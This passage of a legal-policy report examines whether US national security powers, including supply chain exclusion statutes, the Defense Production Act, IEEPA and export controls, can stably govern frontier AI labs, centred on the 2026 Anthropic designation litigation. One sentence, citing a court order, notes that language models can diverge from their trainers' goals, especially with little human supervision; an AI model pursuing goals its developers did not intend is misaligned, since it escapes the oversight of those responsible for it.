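# How stable are national security powers as tools for governing frontier AI labs?

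## What national security powers are and what would make them stable

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026 the US government turned to national security law to deal with such companies. It excluded Anthropic from defense procurement, used export controls to make it withdraw two models, and threatened to compel it to supply the military. Congress wrote the statutes behind these actions mainly to address foreign adversaries, wartime supply and the arms trade.

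A national security power is a legal authority that lets the executive branch act against a company or transaction on security grounds, usually faster and with less process than ordinary regulation. To make an ordinary rule, an agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments, answers the main ones and publishes a final text, which can take years. Section 3252, by contrast, lets the Defense Department exclude suppliers from its most sensitive computer systems. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary must consult the department's procurement officials, sign a finding that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. The section does not require the secretary to hear from the company first.

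Repurposing a statute means using it against a kind of target or conduct that Congress did not have in mind when it passed the law. This can be lawful, because courts apply the words Congress enacted, and broad words often cover cases that nobody foresaw.

### Why frontier models draw security concern

Part of the concern is that the models' abilities are useful to anyone who has them. A model that finds software flaws can help a company patch them or an intruder break in. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organizations to secure their own software. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but a less clear gain in finding them.

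The other part is the government's dependence on its AI suppliers. American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude was also the first frontier model approved for classified networks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). A supplier whose product is so embedded in military systems could in principle do damage by tampering with the product or withdrawing it. It is also hard to guarantee how the product will behave. According to the court's order, language models can diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and the risk rises when a model acts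 with little or no human supervision.

A new drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it can be sold in the United States, and a new airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a similar license to release an AI model. The closest thing is a June 2026 executive order on voluntary government access to top models before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, as the legal news site Lawfare pointed out in October in *The Many Open Questions*. Officials who want to stop or delay a release must therefore rely on a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose.

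### The powers

Five statutes matter most. Two of them, Section 3252 and Section 4713, deal with supply chains. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to every executive agency. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, traces both sections to foreign threats the government had already identified, such as the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE and the Russian cybersecurity firm Kaspersky. Before 2026, the government had never publicly designated a company under Section 3252. Duffy found one public use of the 2018 Act, a 2025 order against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, which covered only contracts with the intelligence community. Anthropic was the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk.

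| Power | Year | Original target | Who may invoke it | What it allows | Against an AI lab so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2011 as a temporary power, permanent since 2018 | Adversaries who might sabotage military and intelligence systems | The Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force | Excluding a supplier or subcontractor from procurement for national security systems | Used against Anthropic, March 2026 |
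| Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | 2018 | Compromised technology, chiefly from suppliers such as Huawei and Kaspersky | The head of any executive agency | Excluding a supplier or subcontractor from an agency's purchases of information technology | Used against Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Defense Production Act | 1950 | Supply for the Korean War and later military needs | The president, and agencies to which the president delegates | Putting defense orders first, allocating materials, funding production, collecting information | Threat of compelled supply against Anthropic, February 2026; reporting duties for developers, 2023 to January 2025 |
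| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | 1977 | Foreign threats to US security, foreign policy or the economy | The president, after declaring a national emergency | Blocking or regulating transactions that involve a foreign interest | No publicly known use or threat against a US lab |
| Export Control Reform Act | 2018 | Foreign access to arms-related and dual-use goods and technology | The president, mostly through the Commerce Department | Requiring a license before controlled goods, software or technology go abroad or to foreign nationals in the United States | Used against Anthropic, June 2026 |

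The Defense Production Act combines several different powers. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a report by Congress's research staff, describes three titles. Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts. Title III pays for new production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and several separate authorities.

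### The legal vocabulary

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Its authority comes from the Constitution or a statute, and it lasts until a president revokes it. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An executive order cannot change a statute. Under a September 2025 order, the Department of Defense goes by the Department of War, the name used in the court papers, but the 1949 statute that named it the Department of Defense is still in force.

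An agency designation is narrower. It is a formal finding about a particular company, product or person, and it has legal consequences. For example, a supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier's products endanger government information systems. It allows the government to exclude that supplier from procurement.

Courts review most agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A judge can set a decision aside if the agency exceeded its statutory power, skipped a required procedure or acted in a way that was "arbitrary and capricious". Review under that last standard is usually limited. The judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and rationally explained its choice, not whether the choice was the best one. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court overturned the repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because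 the agency had never explained why it did not simply require airbags. Judges also defer to the executive on some questions, meaning they accept its judgment, and they defer most on national security.

Lawsuits take months or years, so a company often asks for protection in the meantime. A preliminary injunction is a court order that blocks the disputed action until the judge decides the case. To get one, the challenger must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm a later judgment could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favor blocking the action. Appeals courts weigh similar factors when a company asks for a stay, which suspends an agency's decision during review. Neither ruling finally decides the case. For example, an appeals court refused Anthropic a stay in April 2026 after balancing the harms on each side, but it did not decide the merits,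 according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026).

Summary judgment is final at the trial court level. A judge grants it without a trial when the parties do not genuinely dispute any fact that matters and only legal questions remain. Lawfare reported that both sides in Anthropic's California case agreed that the judge could rule on the written record.

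Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the two supply chain laws send challengers to different ones. A company excluded under the 2018 Act can petition the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of the notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in a federal trial court, the Northern District of California.

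Three judges normally decide a federal appeal. The loser may ask for a rehearing by all the court's active judges ("en banc"), which requires a majority vote of those judges. Courts grant few of these requests. In September 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the Section 4713 designation over one dissent, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked for rehearing in October. The full court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive.

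### Four tests of stability

Labs plan training runs, safety tests and releases months ahead, so a government power can shape those plans only if the labs can predict how officials will use it. A power is stable to the extent that it passes four tests: durability, scope, consistency and exit.

A durable power survives court challenges, its own expiry date and a change of administration. The Defense Production Act has repeatedly expired despite broad support in Congress. Congress has reauthorized it at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The original Act had seven authorities, and in 1953 Congress let four of them expire, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. The other three lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. The law firm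 Haynes Boone advised that during a lapse agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, which suppliers must put ahead of other work, but can arguably still place rated orders under some existing contracts.

Congress has since renewed the Act a few months at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. A stopgap bill then extended the Act to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. The Senate passed that bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and it became law on September 2 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to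 September 2031. Its House committee approved it 41 to 0, but it had no Senate companion as of mid-August.

The duration of the supply chain powers is more settled. Section 4713 originally ran for five years, and Congress later extended it to December 31, 2033. Section 3252 has no expiry date in its text.

Scope concerns whether a company can tell beforehand what will trigger the power. The Defense Production Act is closer to a rule that drivers keep a "proper" speed, which leaves the limit to the police officer, than to a posted limit of 30 miles an hour. Title I applies when the president deems its use "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Administrations of both parties have interpreted the Act as a whole to cover vaccine contracts, munitions, clean energy and minerals. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that the Trump administration added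 gasoline and diesel in October 2026, and that experts doubted the effect on prices.

Many of these uses were subsidies, where the vagueness matters less than it does when the government gives orders. H.R. 7688 would allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would give companies somewhat more warning, but the executive would still declare the emergency.

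Consistency requires that when officials treat similar cases differently, they can state a reason that bears on the purpose of the power. Suppose a health inspector finds the same refrigerator fault in two restaurants, closes the first and gives the second a week to make repairs. Even if the food code is clear, the owner of the closed restaurant will suspect that something other than the fault decided the matter. The inspector might have a good reason, such as the first owner having ignored earlier warnings.

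A measure has an exit if it ends when known conditions are met. If the inspector's closure order lists the repairs and sets a date for a second visit, the owner knows how to reopen. ZTE had no such list in April 2018, when the Commerce Department cut it off from American suppliers for breaking an earlier settlement over sanctions violations. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. ZTE and the department negotiated those terms after the ban took effect, so no company could have known them in advance.

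Section 4713 requires the head of an agency to review exclusions every year and amend them "as appropriate", but it does not list any steps a company can take to have its exclusion lifted. Section 3252 contains no review clause.

A power can be strong without being stable, or weak but very stable, like the power to issue parking fines. Section 3252 is strong because a supplier cannot file a bid protest, the usual way to contest a lost contract, if the secretary decides to keep the reasons for its exclusion secret. Officials could use such a power to end a supplier's defense business quickly, leaving every other supplier unsure who might be next.

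A stable power can still be a bad one. Congress could pass a permanent, clear and evenly applied ban on releasing any new model, with stated conditions for lifting it. The ban would do well on all four tests even if it made no one safer. By contrast, an improvised order might stop a real danger that lawmakers had not foreseen.

### Timeline, February to December 2026

Most of the court dates below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The June and July dates come from Lawfare's October analysis and related news coverage.

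- **February 24:** Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" of its models, and raises both a supply chain designation and the Defense Production Act.
- **February 26:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses.
- **February 27:** President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the designation.
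- **March 4:** Anthropic receives two designation letters dated March 3, one under Section 3252 and one under Section 4713.
- **March 9:** Anthropic files suit in the Northern District of California and petitions the D.C. Circuit.
- **March 26:** The California court grants a preliminary injunction.
- **April 2:** The injunction takes effect and the government appeals to the Ninth Circuit.
- **April 8:** The D.C. Circuit denies a stay of the Section 4713 designation and speeds up the case.
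- **April 15:** A House committee approves H.R. 7688, the Defense Production Act renewal.
- **May 19:** The D.C. Circuit hears oral argument.
- **June:** An executive order calls for a voluntary framework for government access to top models before release.
- **June 12:** The Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.
- **July 1:** The two models return.
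- **August 27:** The California court grants Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims.
- **September 2:** The Defense Production Act's expiry date moves to December 11.
- **September 25:** A D.C. Circuit panel upholds the Section 4713 designation.
- **October 13:** Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.
- **November 20:** The rehearing request is still pending.
- **December 11:** Most Defense Production Act powers expire unless Congress extends them again.

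## Emergency powers and their spread beyond foreign threats

Presidents have found new uses for the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) since 1977, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the largest of them, tariffs on most of the world. None of these uses is publicly known to have involved an American AI lab, but the lawsuits over them give a fair idea of how judges react when the executive uses a security law for a new purpose.

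### Repurposing, broad wording and pretext

Congress wrote IEEPA in response to presidents' use of an older law beyond its original purpose. Congress had passed that law, the Trading with the Enemy Act, in 1917 to control dealings with wartime enemies. Franklin Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close American banks during a financial panic, and Richard Nixon's lawyers relied on it to defend a 10% surcharge on imports in 1971. In 1977 a House committee complained that presidents had turned one section of the law "into something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917". Congress responded that year by confining the old law to wartime and writing IEEPA for peacetime emergencies. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted the committee's complaint in the U.S. Supreme Court's tariff ruling, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

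A use of a law counts as repurposing if it addresses a different problem from the one Congress was trying to solve, judging by the law's text, the committee reports and the way officials first used it. Using the Trading with the Enemy Act to close American banks in peacetime meets that test. Applying a law's broad wording to a new example of the original problem does not count as repurposing. For example, the Treasury has frozen cryptocurrency belonging to North Korean hackers, which is within IEEPA's purpose of freezing a hostile state's money even though cryptocurrency did not exist when Congress passed the law in 1977.

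In 2022 the Treasury used IEEPA to sanction Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments and that North Korean hackers had used. Part of the program ran automatically on a public network, and nobody could change it or switch it off. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury could not sanction that part, because code that nobody can own is not "property" under IEEPA.

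An official acts on a pretext when the stated reason is not the real one, and this can happen in even the most ordinary use of a law. Suppose the Treasury froze a foreign businessman's accounts, claiming that he financed terrorism, but really to help a competitor. It would be using IEEPA against the kind of target Congress intended. Conversely, President Trump may have sincerely believed that his tariffs would reduce drug smuggling, and the Supreme Court struck them down without questioning that belief.

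Courts can mostly decide whether a statute covers a new use by reading it, but proving that the government's stated reason is a pretext requires evidence of what officials were thinking, which judges rarely look for. One exception came in 2019, when the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the Commerce Department's explanation seemed contrived. A single dispute can raise both objections. Duffy, for example, accused the Pentagon of misusing the supply chain laws and of political retribution against Anthropic.

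### How IEEPA works

To use these emergency powers under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The president may use the powers only to deal with that threat, and a new threat needs a new declaration. These requirements are easy to meet in practice. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts cannot review the declaration at all.

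The measure also has to concern property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Congress listed nine things the president can do, such as investigate, block, regulate or prohibit, and eleven kinds of dealings they can apply to, including transfers, imports and exports. Justice Elena Kagan multiplied the two to get 99 possible actions. For example, in January 2001 President Clinton prohibited imports of rough diamonds from Sierra Leone, where rebels were selling them. The president can also demand records and sworn reports. A violation can cost $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a willful violation is a crime.

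Congress made four exceptions in the U.S. Code. The president may not regulate, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, most humanitarian donations, ordinary travel, or trade in "information or informational materials".

An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only a brief notice. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies up to June 2026, some of them under other laws. One, about Iranian oil, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late. The oldest, which Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979, was 46 years old when Trump renewed it in November 2025. In *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, Casey and Rennack (2024) counted 69 emergencies under IEEPA, 39 of them still active, and found that they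 often last nearly a decade.

Congress can do little to limit the president's use of emergency powers. The president must consult it "in every possible instance" and report to it every six months. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such votes have no legal force unless they go to the president for signature. Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so it usually needs two-thirds of each house to override him. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, but the tariffs stayed in place.

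### From frozen assets to apps

Early emergencies concerned governments, such as those of Iran, Nicaragua, South Africa and Libya. In the 1990s presidents began to use the Act against individuals and groups as well, including drug traffickers and terrorist organizations in 1995. These targets were still foreign, as was most of the property.

In May 2019 Trump declared an emergency over information technology from "foreign adversaries", which allowed the Commerce Department to control what technology Americans bought and used in the United States. Trump did not name any country, company or product in the order, as Judge Wendy Beetlestone pointed out in *Marland v. Trump* (E.D. Pa. 2020). Companies could not tell from the order whether they were targets.

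In August 2020 Trump applied this emergency to TikTok, a video app with more than 100 million American users and a Chinese owner, ByteDance. The Commerce Department feared that Beijing would use the app to collect data on Americans and spread propaganda. It had some evidence for this, since ByteDance had put more than 130 Communist Party committee members in management positions, according to the December 2020 ruling in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, published on FindLaw. The department told app stores to stop distributing TikTok and American companies to stop hosting it and carrying its traffic. Together these measures would have shut the app down in the United States.

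Judges blocked the TikTok restrictions three times. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington stopped the app store ban on September 27, hours before it was due to start. Judge Beetlestone blocked the remaining measures on October 30, in a suit by three TikTok creators. Nichols also blocked them in December, in TikTok's own suit.

All three rulings relied on the exception for informational materials. Congress added it in 1988, after officials seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and extended it to every format and medium in 1994. The government argued that it was regulating only deals between businesses, not the videos themselves. According to Treasury & Risk (2020), Nichols wrote that this argument "fails to grapple with IEEPA's text", since Congress had also barred indirect regulation. Beetlestone reasoned that the restrictions would have stopped Americans from exchanging videos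 with each other and with 600 million users abroad. In December, Nichols also found that the department had acted arbitrarily by "failing to consider obvious alternatives", as quoted in JURIST's *Federal judge blocks Trump administration TikTok ban* (2020).

According to *Another Court Rejects Trump’s Censorial Anti-TikTok EO* on Eric Goldman's blog, the Justice Department also lost its argument that courts could not review emergency actions of this kind at all. Its better argument was a practical one, which Jeydel and Egan (2021) describe in *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* The government was concerned that the exception would prevent the president from dealing with a threat. This concern seems valid but incomplete. A hostile state that wanted data on Americans could get around IEEPA by collecting it through an app that also carries speech.

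President Biden revoked the TikTok order in 2021. Three years later, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The security concerns were much the same as in 2020, but this time Congress had addressed them directly in legislation.

The 2019 emergency produced one ban that lasted. In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the Russian firm Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, after sending it a preliminary finding and considering the safeguards the company offered. Kaspersky announced that it would close its American business, and the ban took full effect in September without a court blocking it. Antivirus software was an easier target than TikTok because it has deep access to customers' computers and people don't use it to publish videos or news.

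### The tariff ruling

In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and imposed duties of 25% on most imports from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most from China. In April he declared another emergency, over trade deficits, and imposed duties of at least 10% on imports from almost every trading partner. After several increases, the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

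On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined the parts that decided the case. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in IEEPA. Roberts concluded that they do not authorize a tax. When Congress lets a president set tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and adds limits, such as a maximum rate or a required investigation. The government could not name any statute in which the power to regulate includes the power to tax. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates securities trading, but nobody thinks it can tax trades. None of the other eight verbs in IEEPA authorizes raising revenue either. No earlier president had used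 the Act to impose tariffs. Roberts also noted that the same verbs apply to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax.

Kavanaugh made the best case for the government in his dissent. He argued that since IEEPA lets the president ban imports, it would be odd if the president could not take the milder step of charging a duty on them. He also pointed out that in 1975 an appeals court had interpreted the same words in the 1917 Act to cover Nixon's surcharge, and that Congress reused those words in IEEPA two years later. The majority answered that a tariff is a different kind of power from a ban because it takes money from Americans for the Treasury, and that one limited ruling by a specialized court had not settled what the words meant.

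Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic or political significance. In 2023, for example, the Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not allow the Biden administration to cancel $430 billion of debt. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts's major questions argument, so it is not binding. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. The dissenters would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs statutes, because Congress usually means to give the president wide discretion in that area.

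Roberts rejected an exception for emergency laws. He was more careful about foreign affairs, stressing that the Constitution gives the power to impose peacetime tariffs to Congress alone and leaving open what might apply to other powers. A lab fighting an emergency order therefore could not count on five votes for the doctrine. It would be safer arguing from the words of the statute, as Kagan did.

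The government's need for a statute is usually traced to 1952, when President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the seizure was unlawful. In a concurring opinion that courts still use, Justice Robert Jackson divided presidential actions into three categories. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. If Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where whether the action is lawful depends heavily on circumstances. Power is at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had provided other ways of handling the problem.

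Freezing a sanctioned foreign bank's deposits under IEEPA falls in the first category. The TikTok ban fell in the last, since Congress had expressly protected informational materials. In the tariff case, the government conceded that presidents have no peacetime tariff power of their own, so it had no constitutional argument left once its statutory argument failed. The same would probably be true of an order against releasing software inside the United States, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce.

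### Could IEEPA reach an American lab?

Suppose a president wants to stop an American lab from releasing a model that is very good at hacking, and the lab plans to offer it only to Americans. The president could still name foreign hackers as the threat. But the emergency order has to concern property in which a foreigner has an interest, and a sale between two Americans normally involves no such property.

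The phrase "any interest" is broad, however. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit upheld a freeze on the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity that the Treasury had linked to Hamas, and held that the foreign interest did not have to be legally enforceable. Funds from Gulf states have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a government lawyer could argue that this gives foreigners an interest in everything the two companies own, including their models. But most large American companies have foreign shareholders, so the same argument would turn IEEPA into a general power over American business. A court that refused to read the Act as authorizing tariffs seems unlikely to accept such a broad reading.

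Sales to foreign customers are much easier to control under the Act. A subscription sold to a German company plainly involves a foreign interest, and Roberts described the Act as allowing control of "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". The president would still need a declared emergency that fits, though a new declaration would not take long to write. The 2019 declaration is about foreign technology coming into the country, so it does not fit the export of an American model. None of the 22 declarations on the Brennan Center's list from February 2021 to June 2026 is about AI alone. The closest is a 2023 order on American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI.

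The lab would then argue that its model's answers are informational materials, and the TikTok rulings would help its case. But the Treasury's sanctions rules limit the exception for such materials to those that already exist at the time of the deal, and a chatbot writes its answers on request. In 2011 the Third Circuit accepted this limit when it upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had marketed software to Iranian companies. A 2024 Supreme Court decision reduced the deference courts owe to agencies' interpretations, so the lab might do better today.

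Oddly, the exception might give more protection to a lab that publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, than to one that sells subscriptions. A published file, like a book, exists before anyone downloads it. It is also much harder to take back than a subscription. The government could respond that Congress excluded from the exception some exports controlled to prevent weapons proliferation.

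The president could freeze foreign investors' shares or forbid new foreign investment, but could confiscate the shares only if the United States were engaged in armed hostilities or had been attacked. None of these measures would give the government a say in when the lab releases a model. IEEPA's text therefore does not cover a purely domestic release, although losing every foreign customer might be enough to make a lab give in.

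### Why some new uses survive

Presidents' most durable repurposing of IEEPA, which gets little attention, was to declare an emergency each time the old export control statute expired so that its regulations stayed in force. The Brennan Center lists six such declarations between 1983 and 2001. The last supported the export control system until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018, and Trump renewed that emergency again in August 2025. Congress presumably did not write IEEPA to revive lapsed statutes, but the regulations controlled foreign trade, which is what the Act's verbs describe, and Congress tolerated the arrangement for years.

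Acceptance by Congress can sometimes make up for a lack of statutory authority. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court found that IEEPA did not authorize the president to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, which was part of the deal that freed the embassy hostages. The Court upheld the suspension anyway, partly because Congress had accepted broad executive action in this area. This precedent is unlikely to help officials much against a lab, because the majority in the 2026 tariff case called it "exceedingly narrow", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

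The size of the threat seems to matter less than whether Congress authorized the measure. The government lost the TikTok cases because Congress had excluded such a ban from the president's emergency powers, and it lost the tariff case because Congress had never granted the power to impose tariffs. Nichols and Beetlestone did not base their TikTok rulings on a belief that China was harmless, and Roberts disclaimed any special competence in foreign affairs. The tariffs' novelty counted against them mainly because presidents had relied on other laws to impose tariffs for half a century. Following proper procedure also helps the government, though less decisively. Kaspersky got a hearing of sorts, while the Commerce Department's failure to consider alternatives was an additional ground for blocking the TikTok ban.

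An unlawful measure can still have large effects before the courts strike it down. TikTok got its first injunction before the app store ban began, but importers paid the tariffs for about a year because the lower courts put their own rulings on hold during the appeals. Kavanaugh warned that the government might have to refund billions of dollars, including to importers that had already passed the cost on to customers.

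After losing in the Supreme Court, Trump dropped the IEEPA tariffs and proclaimed new ones under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, another law that no earlier president had used for tariffs. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government's own lawyers had told an appeals court that Section 122 had no "obvious application" to trade deficits. Importers still faced tariffs despite winning the case, though Section 122 caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days.

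## Compelled supply under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act does not require a foreign interest, so the government can use it against an American lab without facing the main obstacle in IEEPA. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make labs report on their largest models, and in February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply the military on the Pentagon's terms.

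### Priority, allocation and information

Title I contains two powers of very different strength. The weaker one lets the government have its orders filled first. Suppose the Army and a bank both want to run large jobs on Claude when Anthropic is short of computing capacity. If the Army has placed a priority order, its job runs first, but both customers get the same product. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes this as the Act's everyday use in defense purchasing, including for software, and considers it well established.

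The stronger power lets the president require any company he finds capable to accept and perform a contract. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, described this broad wording as the kind government lawyers slip into a bill while nobody is paying attention. The government used the allocation power in the Korean War to ration copper and aluminum between military and civilian producers, and during the COVID-19 pandemic to redirect vaccines and test kits. Presidents have otherwise barely used it since the 1950s, so courts have had few chances to rule on its limits.

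Title I also has a limit that is probably less useful to a lab than it looks. Before controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough of it without serious disruption to that market. The statute requires these findings only for that kind of control, although the Congressional Research Service presents them as a general condition for using Title I. An order that makes one lab serve one department would leave most of the civilian market alone, so the president could probably issue it without making the findings.

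Title VII lets the president demand information from "any person" when he considers it necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the Act. The government must keep most of what it collects confidential. A person who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, so the stronger deterrent is the prison term its executives could face.

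### In force until December 11

As of December 5, 2026, the president still has the Title I powers and the Title VII information power, but they end on December 11 under the expiry clause in the U.S. Code, which Congress last amended in September. The Congressional Research Service lists four sections that do not expire, none of which covers compelled supply or information gathering. They concern wage and price controls, legal protection for companies that obey orders, voluntary agreements between companies, and reviews of foreign investment.

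If Hegseth had threatened Anthropic in October 2025, during the Act's last lapse, he could not have followed up with a new priority order. But according to Haynes Boone, a lapse does not stop companies and agencies from carrying out existing rated contracts, so a lab already under one would probably have to keep performing it.

Congress will probably extend the Act again, since it almost always has. But by November 30 it had not passed a successor to the stopgap law that contained the last extension, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. If Congress extends the Act to the same date, labs will know only a few months ahead whether these powers will still exist.

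Some members of Congress want a longer extension. In June 2026, Representative Gary Palmer proposed changing only the expiry date, to September 2031 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Another amendment would have added the reforms in H.R. 7688 to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, 2026).

H.R. 7688 would restrict Title I to declared emergencies and disasters (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If that restriction had been law in February 2026, the administration would have needed a declared emergency that fit a dispute over contract terms. The bill would also limit control of a material's general civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension, but that limit would not cover an order to a single lab. The bill would keep the information power and raise the maximum fine to $100,000.

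Most recent uses of the Act were subsidies, which a company can turn down, so they are a poor guide to how a court would treat an order that a lab cannot refuse. In October 2026, for example, the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

### The 2023 reporting rule

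On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Title VII information power to require AI developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That much computation would have taken ten thousand of the best AI chips of 2023 roughly nine or ten months. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

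A developer above the threshold had to describe its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected them from theft. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get dangerous behavior out of a model. The order did not require a lab to pass any test or wait for approval before releasing a model. The threshold was unusually clear because a lab knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before it starts, so it could tell whether it would have to report.

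Critics objected that safety reporting was not "production". The Act exists to get goods and services made and delivered, and the president may collect information to administer it. If the government does not plan to buy a model, fund it or give it priority, a safety report does not seem to help administer the Act. On this view, Biden was using a supply law to impose safety regulation that Congress had never passed.

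The government could reasonably answer that Title VII also allows studies of whether American industry can support national defense, and that the Commerce Department had long used it to survey manufacturers. A military that plans to rely on AI has reason to ask whether the models are reliable and whether a foreign spy could steal them. This argument supports an occasional survey better than it supports permanent reporting on every large model, including models the military will never use. No court ruled on the question.

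President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to require quarterly reports, but had not finalized it. A final regulation would have been somewhat harder to remove, because the new administration would probably have had to invite public comments before repealing it.

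The reporting rule therefore did not last, even though the statute behind it did. Rozenshtein points out that the 2026 threat was a much more coercive use of the Act than the one Republicans had called "overreach" under Biden. The 2023 order also gave the next administration a useful precedent by making it harder for a lab to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

### What Hegseth could have demanded

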